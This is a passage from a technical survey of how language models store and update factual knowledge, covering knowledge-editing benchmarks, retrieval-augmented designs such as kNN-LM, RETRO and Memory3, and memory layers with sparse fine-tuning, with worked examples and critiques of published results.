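The CounterFact results in the table aren't directly comparable to ROME's much higher scores of 96.4% for generalization and 75.4% for specificity, because the two experiments used different models and scoring, and ROME made only one edit at a time. For efficacy, Liu and colleagues require the new answer to be the model's top prediction, while Meng and colleagues required only that it be more probable than the old one. By the stricter standard, an edit that nearly always works in its original wording may fail about half the time when someone rephrases the question.

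Low specificity is harder to interpret because it can reflect what a model didn't know before editing. On ZsRE, GPT-2 XL answered only 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly before any edit, and ROME left that figure unchanged. The CounterFact score of 11.3% after 1,000 edits may have a similar explanation, but it isn't evidence that edits leave unrelated answers intact.

Edits also have to work when a person gives the model an instruction instead of the start of a sentence. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents RoSE, an editor built for cases where several edits concern the same subject, and tests how well its edits work when the model follows instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE beat AlphaEdit and two methods designed for long series of edits, but only up to 20 edits. Its overall score was 67.3% at 20 edits and 59.2% at 40. On Qwen2.5-7B, it was still ahead at 40 edits, with 64.9%.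 Even 40 edits is few for a model that has to be kept up to date.

Real updates are also more complicated than replacing one city with another. Thede and colleagues built the benchmark WikiBigEdit in 2025 from changes to Wikidata, and Liu and colleagues cite their work for the finding that editing methods that ignore earlier edits typically degrade after a few hundred edits. Liu and colleagues' new method directly addresses that problem, but their main results come from CounterFact and ZsRE, so they don't show how well it handles a stream of real changes.

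Some recent editors leave the weights unchanged. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) presents LightEdit, which is designed for long series of updates. LightEdit selects relevant facts from a store, adds them to the question, and lowers the probability of the model's old answer as the model writes. It outperformed existing editors on three benchmarks. This method avoids accumulated damage to the weights, but it moves the new knowledge back into the context window.

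### Architecture, method or data

Most of these failures don't require a new architecture to fix, because researchers reduced them in ordinary transformers:

| Failure | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a document teaches the model little about it | Small data budget | More varied text from the same document teaches it much more |
| Learning unknown facts increases hallucination | Training method | Stopping early, or training the model to say "I don't know", largely prevents it |
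| An edited fact doesn't work in reverse | Editing method | The calculation changes the output for only one subject's key |
| The model collapses after a few thousand edits | Editing method | Recalculating all the edits from the original weights avoids it for at least 10,000 |
| New facts fade as training continues | Training method and shared weights | Batch size and wording change the speed, but the facts still fade |

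The order of the training data also affects how quickly a model learns new facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) describes training Gemma-2-9B further, without changing its architecture, on dated records about people. Each person's recent records were in chronological order. The model's accuracy on undated questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%. It then learned replacements for old facts in fewer steps. The original model needed 1.3 times as many, and a model trained on the same records in random order needed 1.8 times as many.

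The architecture explains fading better than it explains the other failures, because new facts share their weights with old ones. In ROME's formula, changing the value stored for one key also changes the output for any key that overlaps with it. This isn't unique to transformers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies ROME to a language model of a different design, on the grounds that any weight matrix of this kind can serve as a memory of keys and values.

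Changing only a few memory slots, or a few rows of an n-gram table, should reduce the overlap, since the model never reads those entries for most inputs, but it can't eliminate it. *Writability and the Pathway* (2026) points out that the model can read the same row of such a table for different inputs, and that the output of every row then passes through the same weights. Writing a fact to a known address can still change the model's answers elsewhere, and a new question about the same fact can fail to retrieve it.

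## kNN-LM, RETRO and their successors: looking facts up in an outside store

Storing a fact outside the weights can't overwrite anything inside them. The simplest way to use such a fact is to paste it into the prompt, but some researchers have built the lookup into the model's prediction step. Their designs differ mainly in where the retrieved information enters: after the last layer, inside the layers, or in the text the model is writing.

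### kNN-LM: predicting from similar passages

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, which adds an outside store to a trained transformer without training it further.

To build the store, a program runs the model once over a collection of text. At every position it saves a key, which is the vector the model has computed for the text so far, and a value, which is the token that came next. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" produces an entry whose key represents "Marie Curie was born in" and whose value is "Warsaw". WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, produces 103 million entries.

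When the model has to predict a token, the program compares the vector for the current text with the stored keys and takes the k closest entries (1,024 in the experiments). Each of these neighbours votes for its own next token, and closer ones count for more:

p_kNN(y) = (sum of exp(−d) over neighbours whose value is y) / (sum of exp(−d) over all neighbours)

Here d is the squared distance between a neighbour's key and the current vector. The final prediction mixes the vote with the model's own probabilities:

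p(y) = λ · p_kNN(y) + (1 − λ) · p_LM(y)

Suppose the current text is "Marie Curie's birthplace was", and the search returns three neighbours (the numbers are invented):

| Stored text | Next token | d | exp(−d) | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in | Warsaw | 1 | 0.368 | 0.705 |
| Pierre Curie was born in | Paris | 2 | 0.135 | 0.259 |
| The physicist grew up in | Warsaw | 4 | 0.018 | 0.035 |

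Warsaw gets 0.74 of the vote and Paris 0.26. If the model alone gives Warsaw a probability of 0.30 and Paris 0.40, then with λ = 0.25 the mixture is

Warsaw: 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.410
Paris: 0.25 × 0.26 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.365

and the right answer moves into first place.

In one of the paper's real examples, a passage about the rugby player Joseph Warbrick breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The next word is "development", and the model alone gave it a probability of 12.4%. The store contained another sentence about Warbrick's impact on the development of something, and this one neighbour received 99.8% of the weight among those retrieved. With λ at 0.25, the best setting for this collection, the combined probability of "development" is about 34%.

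Khandelwal and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Their transformer had 247 million parameters:

| Training text | Text in the store | Test text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | None | WikiText-103 | 18.65 |
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | None | Wikipedia | 19.59 |
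| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | None | Wikipedia | 15.17 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | None | Books | 34.84 |
| Wikipedia, 3 billion tokens | Books | Books | 20.47 |
| Books | None | Books | 11.89 |

The score of 16.12 was a record in 2019. The fifth row is the most striking, because looking up three billion tokens worked better than training on them. But the model was small, with room for about 62 megabytes of facts at 2 bits per parameter, and a larger one might have learned more from the training.

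Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether memorizing the training text in the weights would help as much as the store. They trained a second copy of the model until it could predict every token of its training text, then mixed its predictions with those of the original. This lowered perplexity by 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the store and 0.2 for an n-gram model. The weights could hold the text, but the model that had memorized it helped little on new text. They conjecture that transformers are good at recognising when two passages are alike, and that adding a separate store takes advantage of this ability without damaging it.

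However, part of kNN-LM's gain does not come from the outside store. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that combining two of the model's own internal vectors, one from attention and one from the feed-forward layer, recovered 55% of the gain without retrieval. Approximate search also gave better results than exact search, which is odd if the benefit comes from finding the right record.

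### Better perplexity, but no better text

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) compared what a small GPT-2 wrote with and without a store. The store cut the model's perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. Three English teachers and editors each read 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the one written without the store 51% of the time. Automatic measures showed no consistent improvement either, and the names in the text were no more accurate with the store.

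The store had made the prediction worse for most tokens and better for only 42%. The mixing formula explains how perplexity can still fall. If none of the neighbours is followed by the right token, a λ of 0.25 reduces that token's probability by only a quarter. If all of them are, the gain can be much larger. In another of the 2019 examples, about the Gallipoli campaign, the right word would go from 2.5% to about 27%. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so one such success makes up for about eight complete misses, although a reader still notices the misses.

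A second problem is that when the model generates text, the search is based on the model's own words instead of a real article. As the text gets longer, the predictions from the retrieved neighbours spread over more tokens faster than the model's own predictions do, and retrieval becomes less reliable.

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested kNN-LMs on tasks from sentiment classification to questions that combine several facts. The models did well when recognising a pattern in the input was enough, but struggled when they had to combine pieces of information. They still got such questions wrong even with perfect retrieval. This is perhaps to be expected, because the store's predictions are added after the last layer, when the model has no computation left in which to use them. If a question asks where Russ's spouse was born, the store can't supply the spouse's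 name in time for the model to look up the birthplace.

A kNN-LM stores a fact after a single mention, which ordinary training rarely achieves. But it looks the fact up by the words that came before it, so it would probably also suffer from the reversal curse.

### Reading retrieved passages inside the network

RETRO, which Borgeaud and colleagues described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), brings in retrieved text earlier in its computation. It divides the current text into chunks of 64 tokens and searches a database for passages similar to each chunk. A small separate encoder turns each passage into vectors. Some layers of the main model have an extra step, cross-attention, between ordinary attention and the feed-forward layer. Cross-attention works like ordinary attention, except that the keys and values come from the retrieved passages instead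 of the current text. The model can therefore use information from a passage in later layers.

In RETRO, a token can only use passages retrieved for the previous chunk, according to *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers* (2023). This keeps the search from using words that the model has yet to predict, but if the subject changes in the middle of a chunk, the passages are still about the old subject. Working in chunks lets RETRO search only once per 64 tokens, while a kNN-LM searches for every token. *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (2023) says that retrieving by chunk makes a database of trillions of tokens practical.

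The Memorizing Transformer applies nearest-neighbour search to attention. It keeps the keys and values from earlier parts of a long text and lets the model attend to the closest ones. This extends the context window but doesn't supply a library of facts. *Memory3* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that saving keys and values for a large knowledge base would take up far too much space.

Their own model does store a knowledge base this way, by keeping only a sparse selection of the keys and values. The model reads each text once in advance and saves the selected vectors. When it later writes, it retrieves the relevant ones and attends to them together with the current text. RETRO has to encode a passage again every time it retrieves it. Yang and colleagues call the result explicit memory, a third form beside the weights and the key-value cache, and compare the options to human memory:

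| Where the fact is | Human counterpart | Work to write it | Work to read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Common expressions | Training | Matrix multiplication |
| Explicit memory | A book one has read | Encoding the text once | Attention |
| Plain text | An open-book exam | None | Encoding the text each time |

They choose between these by total cost. For a fact that the model will use n times in its working life, that is

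cost = cost of writing + n × cost of reading

For the model of 2.4 billion parameters, explicit memory took the least compute for any fact with an expected use of between about 0.5 and 13,400 times. Rarer facts should stay as text, and more common ones should go into the weights. The upper figure is based on a rough minimum for training compute, so the real limit may be higher. Even so, a service with hundreds of millions of users could use fairly obscure facts often enough to exceed it, and under the formula those facts should also go into the weights.

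The paper's second argument is a version of the complaint that transformers have no lookup mechanism. Yang and colleagues estimate that a model with 10 billion parameters uses at least a billion bits of stored knowledge for each token, when 10,000 would be enough. A mixture of experts usually reduces this by a factor of 4 to 32, which is still far more than the model needs.

The 2.4-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored higher than much larger models of the time and generated text faster than models that had to read retrieved text. The paper describes this as a preliminary experiment and warns that the results may not be comparable with those of the best models.

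*Knowledge Capsules* (Ju, Weng and colleagues, 2026) stores single statements instead of passages. Each capsule contains a subject, a relation and an object, for instance that infection with a certain tick-borne virus causes fever, plus a pointer to its source sentence. An unmodified language model extracts the capsules from documents, turns each into a short sentence, and saves the keys and values it computes for that sentence. To answer a question, the system follows links between capsules, picks the most relevant ones, and places their saved keys and values at the front of the key-value cache. The paper reports better accuracy than systems that only paste retrieved text into the prompt.

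Ju and colleagues argue that pasted text competes with every other token for attention, while their capsules take part in attention directly. This contrast seems overstated, because the saved vectors are what the model would have computed from the same short sentences, and they compete in the same softmax. The system also puts the original sentences in the prompt, so its advantage may come more from which facts it selects and how tidily they are written than from how they enter the network.

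### Keeping facts out of the weights on purpose

All these models still learn facts in ordinary training, and the store adds to what they learn. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes a way to prevent much of that learning. GPT-4o first marked facts in a sample of the training text, and a smaller model learned from those examples to mark the rest. The method then saved each fact in a database and inserted a lookup into the training text where the fact occurs. For example, a sentence about Curie would contain a request for her birthplace, followed by the answer, "Warsaw".

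During training, the loss excludes the tokens that the database returns, so the model learns to request Marie Curie's birthplace at the right moment but isn't trained to predict "Warsaw". In use, the model writes the request, a program fetches the record, and the model continues writing. Models trained this way reached lower perplexity than ordinary ones over the same amount of training. If the weights really don't contain the fact, they can't contradict the database, which would remove one source of interference between recalled facts and current text.

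Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to work this way. Their first theorem concerns a model that must answer from its weights. Let there be N names, each with a set of attributes, and let attribute a have Vₐ possible values. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) different settings. To be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least one setting for each, so

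P ≥ (N / b) × (log₂ V₁ + log₂ V₂ + …)

The number of parameters must grow in proportion to the number of facts. This follows from a counting argument that holds for any architecture. The biography experiments suggest using 2 for b in practice.

For the second theorem, Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that can query a database and answers every question correctly, however many names the database contains. It identifies the requested attribute, writes a query, copies the name into it, and then copies the returned value into its answer. The transformer's size depends only on the number of attributes and grows at most with the square of that number.

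The two theorems rest on different assumptions:

- The limit on weights is for the worst case, in which every combination of values is possible. When facts are related, a model needs fewer parameters. In the experiments, giving members of a family the same birthplace and address had this effect.
- The result for lookup requires questions in fixed wording, with the name cleanly separated from the rest, and short enough to fit in the context window.
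- The database must already contain every fact and return the right one whenever the query is well formed.
- The transformer with eight layers exists, but the theorem doesn't show that training would find it.

"Unbounded" recall also means only that the model can recall more facts without adding parameters, though the database still has to grow. The proof covers any store that answers queries, so it supports using a plain file as much as a memory module.

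Small transformers trained from scratch behaved much as the theorems predict. Without a database, they needed about 8 more parameters for each additional fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. With a database, they still memorized the answers until there were about 1,000 facts. Beyond that, they learned to write queries, the number of parameters they needed stopped growing, and they could use databases they had never seen.

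The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and SmolLM models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters, on up to 50,000 invented facts. Memorizing the facts lowered the models' scores, especially those of the small models, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage. Learning to query left the scores almost unchanged and took fewer than 20 training steps, although training could become unstable if it went on too long. The memorizing models had very likely seen each fact in only one wording, so the comparison probably puts them at an unnecessary disadvantage.

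### Training a second network to imitate the store

Searching a large store for every token is slow. *Memory Decoder* (2025) describes a method that uses the store only during training. A second transformer learns to reproduce the neighbours' vote from the text alone, by minimising

loss = β × (distance from the neighbours' vote) + (1 − β) × (ordinary next-token loss)

The store can be discarded afterwards. The main model and the second network process the same text in parallel, and the kNN-LM formula combines their predictions. On biomedical text, a 1.5-billion-parameter model took 1.28 times as long with this memory as without it, compared with 1.51 times when retrieved text was added to its input and 2.17 times with kNN-LM.

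Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, enlarged the memory to 6.9 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion tokens. To get the votes, they had to search a store of 207 billion entries once for each entry. They compressed every key from 4,096 numbers to 256 and divided the search among many processors. Then they attached the memory to models from Pythia, an older family trained on the same text:

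| Model | Total parameters | Average on 17 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.4 billion | 29.86 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 36.30 |
| Pythia-12B | 12 billion | 37.24 |
| Pythia-410M with the memory | 7.3 billion | 37.34 |
| Pythia-6.9B with the memory | 13.8 billion | 37.79 |

Wei and colleagues emphasise that the smallest model with the memory matched a 12-billion-parameter model. But the memory was itself a fully trained Pythia-6.9B that then received as much training again. The fourth row therefore combines a small model with a 6.9-billion-parameter language model trained for twice as long as the original. This combination beats the original Pythia-6.9B by one point, and longer training alone might account for some of that.

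In a fairer test on specialist texts, the researchers trained two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the same text with the same amount of computation, but used the neighbours' votes to train only one of them. They then attached each copy to an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On a biology benchmark, the larger model scored 4.8 alone, 11.3 with the ordinary copy and 20.0 with the copy trained with the votes. On a legal benchmark, the scores were 32.7, 38.0 and 41.9. So imitating the votes teaches something that next-token prediction misses. The biology figures look especially good partly because the training text and the test came from the same dataset.

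The memory in this design is an ordinary transformer, with its facts spread through its weights. Developers can enlarge it separately or replace a legal memory with a medical one, but it has no individual entries to look up or change. The limit in the first theorem also applies to it.

### Wrong neighbours, slow searches and stale entries

These systems make different kinds of retrieval errors. A kNN-LM may retrieve text that is similar in form but about something else. For a sentence about a band's tour that breaks off after "1997–", the neighbours included one about a rugby league club and one about *The X-Files*, though the right passage still outweighed them. A limited memory model depends on whether the annotator identified the fact and stored it under a name that the model later looks up.

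Searching has become faster since 2019, when Khandelwal and colleagues needed about 25 minutes to process 250,000 tokens, or 6 milliseconds per token. The need for storage is harder to avoid, since even with each key compressed to 64 bytes, the keys for three billion tokens of Wikipedia take up more than 180 gigabytes.

An entry can go stale because the world has changed or because the model has. Stored vectors only make sense to the network that computed them. The Memorizing Transformer faces this even during training, since the weights keep changing while older keys and values stay in its cache. Stores of plain text and records don't have that problem:

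| System | To change one fact | If the main model's weights change |
|---|---|---|
| kNN-LM | Find and replace every entry made from text that states it | Compute all the keys again |
| RETRO | Replace the passages that state it | The text remains usable |
| Memory3 | Replace the passages and encode them again | Encode everything again |
| Knowledge Capsules | Replace the capsule and its vectors | Compute all the vectors again |
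| Limited memory model | Change one record | The records remain usable |
| Memory Decoder | Train or edit the second network | It remains usable if the vocabulary stays the same |

Updating the store may not change the prediction, because the main model can still have the old fact in its weights. Suppose the main model in a kNN-LM gives a former prime minister's name a probability of 0.90 and the new one's 0.05, while every neighbour retrieved from the updated store has the new name. With λ, the weight given to the neighbours, at 0.25, the old name still gets 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68, and the new one about 0.29. Khandelwal and colleagues found that a λ of 0.65 worked best when the store covered a different kind of text from the training data, and that setting would make the new name more likely than the old one. But λ is the same for every token, so raising it also gives the neighbours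 more weight where they are wrong.

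## Memory layers: trainable slots and sparse updates

Changing a kNN-LM's main model means rebuilding its store. A memory layer avoids this by putting the store inside the network and training the two together. The store is a large table of learned keys and values that replaces a feed-forward layer. The table is an explicit memory module, but it holds no text, so nobody can find Marie Curie's birthplace by reading its entries.

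An ordinary feed-forward layer compares the incoming vector with a few thousand keys and can use every match. A memory layer may have millions of keys, but it uses only the k best matches. For an incoming vector x, it computes a query q(x), scores each slot by q(x) · kᵢ, and keeps the set I of the k slots with the highest scores. The output is

m(x) = sum of wᵢvᵢ over the slots in I

where the weights wᵢ are the softmax of those k scores. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, used k = 32 and four heads, each with its own query. A token therefore read at most 128 of the 262,144 slots in their main experiments.

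### A million slots, two thousand comparisons

Reading 32 slots is cheap, but finding the best 32 would normally mean comparing the query with every key. Lample and colleagues got round this with product keys. Picture the slots as cells in a grid with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, which makes 1,048,576 slots. Each row i has a half-key cᵢ and each column j has a half-key c′ⱼ. The key of a slot is its row's half-key followed by its column's. If the layer also cuts the query into halves q₁ and q₂, the score of a slot is

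score(i, j) = q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · c′ⱼ

The layer only has to make 2,048 comparisons, between q₁ and the 1,024 row keys and between q₂ and the 1,024 column keys. If the full query has 512 numbers, each comparison takes 256 multiplications, for a total of about 524,000. Comparing the full query with all of the roughly one million full keys would take about 537 million multiplications.

The layer can skip nearly all of the million sums that remain. It keeps the best k rows and the best k columns and adds scores only where they cross, which takes 1,024 sums for k = 32. The search is still exact. If a row isn't among the best k, k other rows score higher in every column, so none of its slots can be among the best k overall.

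Here is the same procedure with three rows, three columns and k = 2. The half-scores, in brackets, are invented:

| | Column A (3) | Column B (1) | Column C (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 (5) | 8 | 6 | Skipped |
| Row 2 (4) | 7 | 5 | Skipped |
| Row 3 (1) | Skipped | Skipped | Skipped |

The two best slots score 8 and 7. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer returns 0.73 times the first slot's value plus 0.27 times the second's.

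The grid lowered perplexity, even though all the slots in a row share half of their key. With 147,000 slots, product keys gave a perplexity of 20.7, against 22.1 for separate full keys, which left about 90% of the slots unused. With a million slots, the product-key model used only 26% of them until the researchers normalised the queries, which raised the share to 80% and lowered perplexity from 19.8 to 18.0. A version with no memory had a perplexity of 23.0.

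In a larger test on 28 billion words of news, a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer reached a perplexity of 15.6. A 24-layer transformer without one reached 16.0 and ran at about half the speed.

The memory worked worst in the first layer and best in the later middle layers. Lample and colleagues suspect that a useful query needs more abstract features than those in the raw input. Product keys therefore only partly address the complaint that transformers have no lookup, because the early layers must still recognise a name before the model can query for it.

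### Factual gains at the same computation

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, trained much larger versions at Meta. Their simplest design replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. An improved one, Memory+, replaced three feed-forward layers, all reading from one shared table, and added a gate that depends on the input. They trained models with 134 million to 1.3 billion ordinary parameters on a trillion tokens. They compared these with ordinary (dense) models and with two other ways of adding parameters at little extra computation: a mixture of experts, and PEER, which retrieves a pair of vectors where a memory layer retrieves one. At the largest of these sizes, the results on two sets of factual questions and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical sense, were:

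| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| PEER | 3.6 billion | 12.3 | 42.5 | 73.3 |
| Memory+, 1 million slots | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory+, 64 million slots | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |
| Llama 2 7B, with ten times the training computation | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 | 78.4 |

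The gain over the dense model is large, and largest on factual questions, as the case for lookup predicts. The comparison with the mixture of experts is less convincing because that model seems to be a weak baseline. It had only four experts per layer at this size, and it did slightly worse on TriviaQA than a dense model with little more than a third of its parameters. Its routing also changed between training, when each expert selected its tokens, and testing, when each token selected one expert. PEER performed almost as well as Memory+, so dividing the parameters into very small pieces may account for much of the benefit, whatever form the pieces take.

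Adding slots brought diminishing returns. Increasing the number from 16 million to 64 million raised the TriviaQA score by 3.5 points but the NaturalQuestions score by only 0.6.

The researchers also built an 8-billion-parameter model with 16 million slots, which hold another 64 billion parameters. After training on a trillion tokens, it beat its dense counterpart by 4.5 points on TriviaQA, 3.4 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 1.8 on NaturalQuestions. It did slightly worse on PIQA and scored 42.2 against the dense model's 44.2 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. After 200 billion tokens, it had led by 8.8 points on MMLU. Berges and colleagues conclude that memory helps a model learn facts faster. The shrinking MMLU lead may also mean that a dense model catches up with enough training, though the lead on NaturalQuestions grew.

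Memory layers also cannot replace all of a model's feed-forward layers. Performance improved as the number of memory layers rose to about three, but with six the loss was the same as with one. Memory layers are hard to run quickly, because they do little arithmetic and spend their time fetching scattered vectors, which standard software does inefficiently. The researchers wrote their own code that made this step six times faster, but they say large-scale production use would still take substantial engineering.

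ByteDance's UltraMem, the subject of *Ultra-Sparse Memory Network* (2024), starts from the same grid of product keys. A mixture of experts outperformed it in the comparison at 151 million parameters. Its successor, *UltraMemV2* (2025), reaches 120 billion parameters. Several newer designs, listed in *STAPLE* (2026), replace the learned keys with addresses determined by the tokens. *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* (2026) keeps the keys but rewrites the slots as the model processes text, whereas in a standard memory layer the slots stay fixed after training.

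### Training only the slots that a new fact uses

A bigger table helps with facts in the original training data. A developer might be able to add later facts by writing each one into a few slots that most inputs never read. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory of a million slots had replaced the middle feed-forward layer before the original training.

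Training every slot that the new text reads doesn't work well, because some of those slots also serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore looked for slots that were unusually active on the new text. They borrowed a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the words that distinguish one document from others. For slot i and a batch of training text,

score(i) = (reads of slot i / reads of all slots) × log((B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1))

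B is the number of batches of ordinary web text run through the model beforehand (1,000 in the main experiments), and bᵢ is the number of those batches in which the model read slot i at least once.

Suppose a batch makes 100,000 reads. One slot accounts for 500 of them, but 999 of the 1,000 background batches also read it. Its score is 0.005 × log(1001/1000), or about 0.000005. Another slot accounts for only 100 reads, but just nine background batches read it. Its score is 0.001 × log(1001/10), or about 0.0046, which is about 900 times higher. The first slot probably does something general, so the method leaves it unchanged and trains the second.

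At each step, the method trains the values of the t highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else, including the keys. The model therefore reads the same slots for a given text after the update as before. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this guarantees that the model's output for that text stays the same if none of those slots has changed.

Lin and colleagues compared this with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model uses W + BA. LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but the added matrices still affect how the model processes every token.

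The models learned 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another. For each fact, the researchers filled a batch with 64 paraphrases of a single statement and trained at most 500 slots. They then checked how much the models had forgotten by testing them on NaturalQuestions, which wasn't part of the training:

| Method | What it trains | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 89% |
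| LoRA | Added matrices throughout the network | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Up to 500 slots per step | 11% |

All three had learned the new facts about equally well. The percentages are relative to a low starting score, about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions for the ordinary model, but the difference is still very large. In a second test, the models learned from 1,824 passages of Wikipedia, each rewritten in many ways, with up to 10,000 trainable slots per step. The three methods again reached the same accuracy on questions about the passages, and sparse memory fine-tuning again forgot much less. It also did better when the researchers varied the learning rates and other settings of each method.

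This model reads many slots for a single fact, rather than one slot that records it. The researchers looked for slots that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it, and typically found between 100 and 500. They found 169 for the name of the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* (Vienna), and training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly. The question about the first US-born winner of golf's British Open required training 100 slots.

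The answer carries over because the statement and question overlap, and that overlap depends on learned addresses. In *Writability and the Pathway*, changing only the rows of a table addressed by hashed word sequences let the model reproduce all 50 trained sentences, but only 5.3% of its responses to questions contained the expected answer. Lin and colleagues' result provides little evidence about the reversal curse, however, because their model was trained on the fact in both orders, with Vienna before *Rising Damp* in some paraphrases and after it in others.

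It isn't clear how long such a memory would last. If no two facts shared a slot, 1,000 facts at 500 slots each would fill nearly half the table. Beyond some point, new facts must overwrite slots that older ones need. The survey *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists interference over long streams of updates as an open problem. It also classes sparse memory fine-tuning with memories filled before the model goes into service. A user can't teach such a model a fact just by mentioning it, because a developer still has to run the training.

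### Adding a memory to a finished model

Most existing models have no memory layers, so Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan tried adding them to a trained model. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, they replaced three feed-forward layers of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B with memory layers and trained these on general text until the model worked again. They then taught it new question-answer pairs. With sparse updates, the model learned quickly and forgot little, while with full fine-tuning it forgot more and learned less. The full fine-tuning baseline was probably poorly tuned, since full fine-tuning learned as much as the other methods in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The group also tried a second rule for choosing slots, which compares how often the new text and the background text use each slot, and it worked better on one dataset and worse on another.

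The group's next paper has a more informative comparison. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, trained the same model on 60,000 medical exam questions. They either replaced three feed-forward layers with memory or kept those layers and added memory beside them. These are the results with the second slot-choice rule:

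| Method | Medical questions | TriviaQA | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| Memory added, sparse updates | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| Memory as a replacement, sparse updates | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory caused almost no forgetting, which supports the original finding. But it gained only 2.5 points on the medical questions, about half as much as LoRA or full fine-tuning, whereas Lin and colleagues found no such gap. Gupta and colleagues report only one LoRA configuration, so a gentler one that also gained 2.5 points might have caused much less forgetting than the one they tested.

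The replacement version updated equally few slots per step but still lost more on TriviaQA than LoRA did, probably because removing three trained feed-forward layers had already damaged the model before it saw any medical questions. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from the effect of the earlier stage, in which they trained the new memory on general text. Testing the model between the two stages would have separated the two effects.

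### The memory layer or the small update

Lin and colleagues found that a memory layer alone doesn't prevent forgetting. When they fine-tuned all the weights of the memory model, its loss on a set of school maths problems rose to 3.87, compared with less than 1.5 after sparse updates. Training every slot used by a batch also caused more forgetting than training only the selected slots, though the model learned about as much.

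Forgetting seems to depend on how many other inputs use the weights that change, so changing few weights isn't enough to prevent it. In the Michigan experiment, LoRA trained about 9 million weights. Sparse updates changed at most 1.4 million at a time but could change up to 44 million over the whole run, and they still caused less forgetting than LoRA.

If so, a memory layer may be unnecessary, provided that an ordinary transformer has enough weights that few inputs use. The comparison needs four cases, and Lin and colleagues ran three:

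| | Train all the weights | Train a few weights specific to the new text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Severe forgetting | Missing |
| Transformer with a memory layer | Severe forgetting | Little forgetting |

The missing experiment would apply the same selection rule to the value rows of ordinary feed-forward layers. In the model that Lin and colleagues used, 500 slots contain 512,000 numbers, the same number as 250 rows of a feed-forward layer's second matrix. Researchers could score those rows by how strongly the new text activates them compared with web text, train the top 250, and compare forgetting with that from training the memory slots, at the same level of learning.

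One reason to expect the memory layer to do better is that each of its heads reads only 32 slots out of a million, while a typical input in Geva and colleagues' study activated hundreds of the 4,096 keys in each feed-forward layer. An ordinary layer may not have 250 rows that matter for one fact and little else.

Related work suggests that sparse updates also help in ordinary models. *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method that trains only selected feed-forward units and reduces forgetting while improving performance on the new task. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that restricting training to a small subset of parameters consistently reduces forgetting. But it includes some uses of LoRA, so its notion of a sparse update is much broader than Lin and colleagues'.

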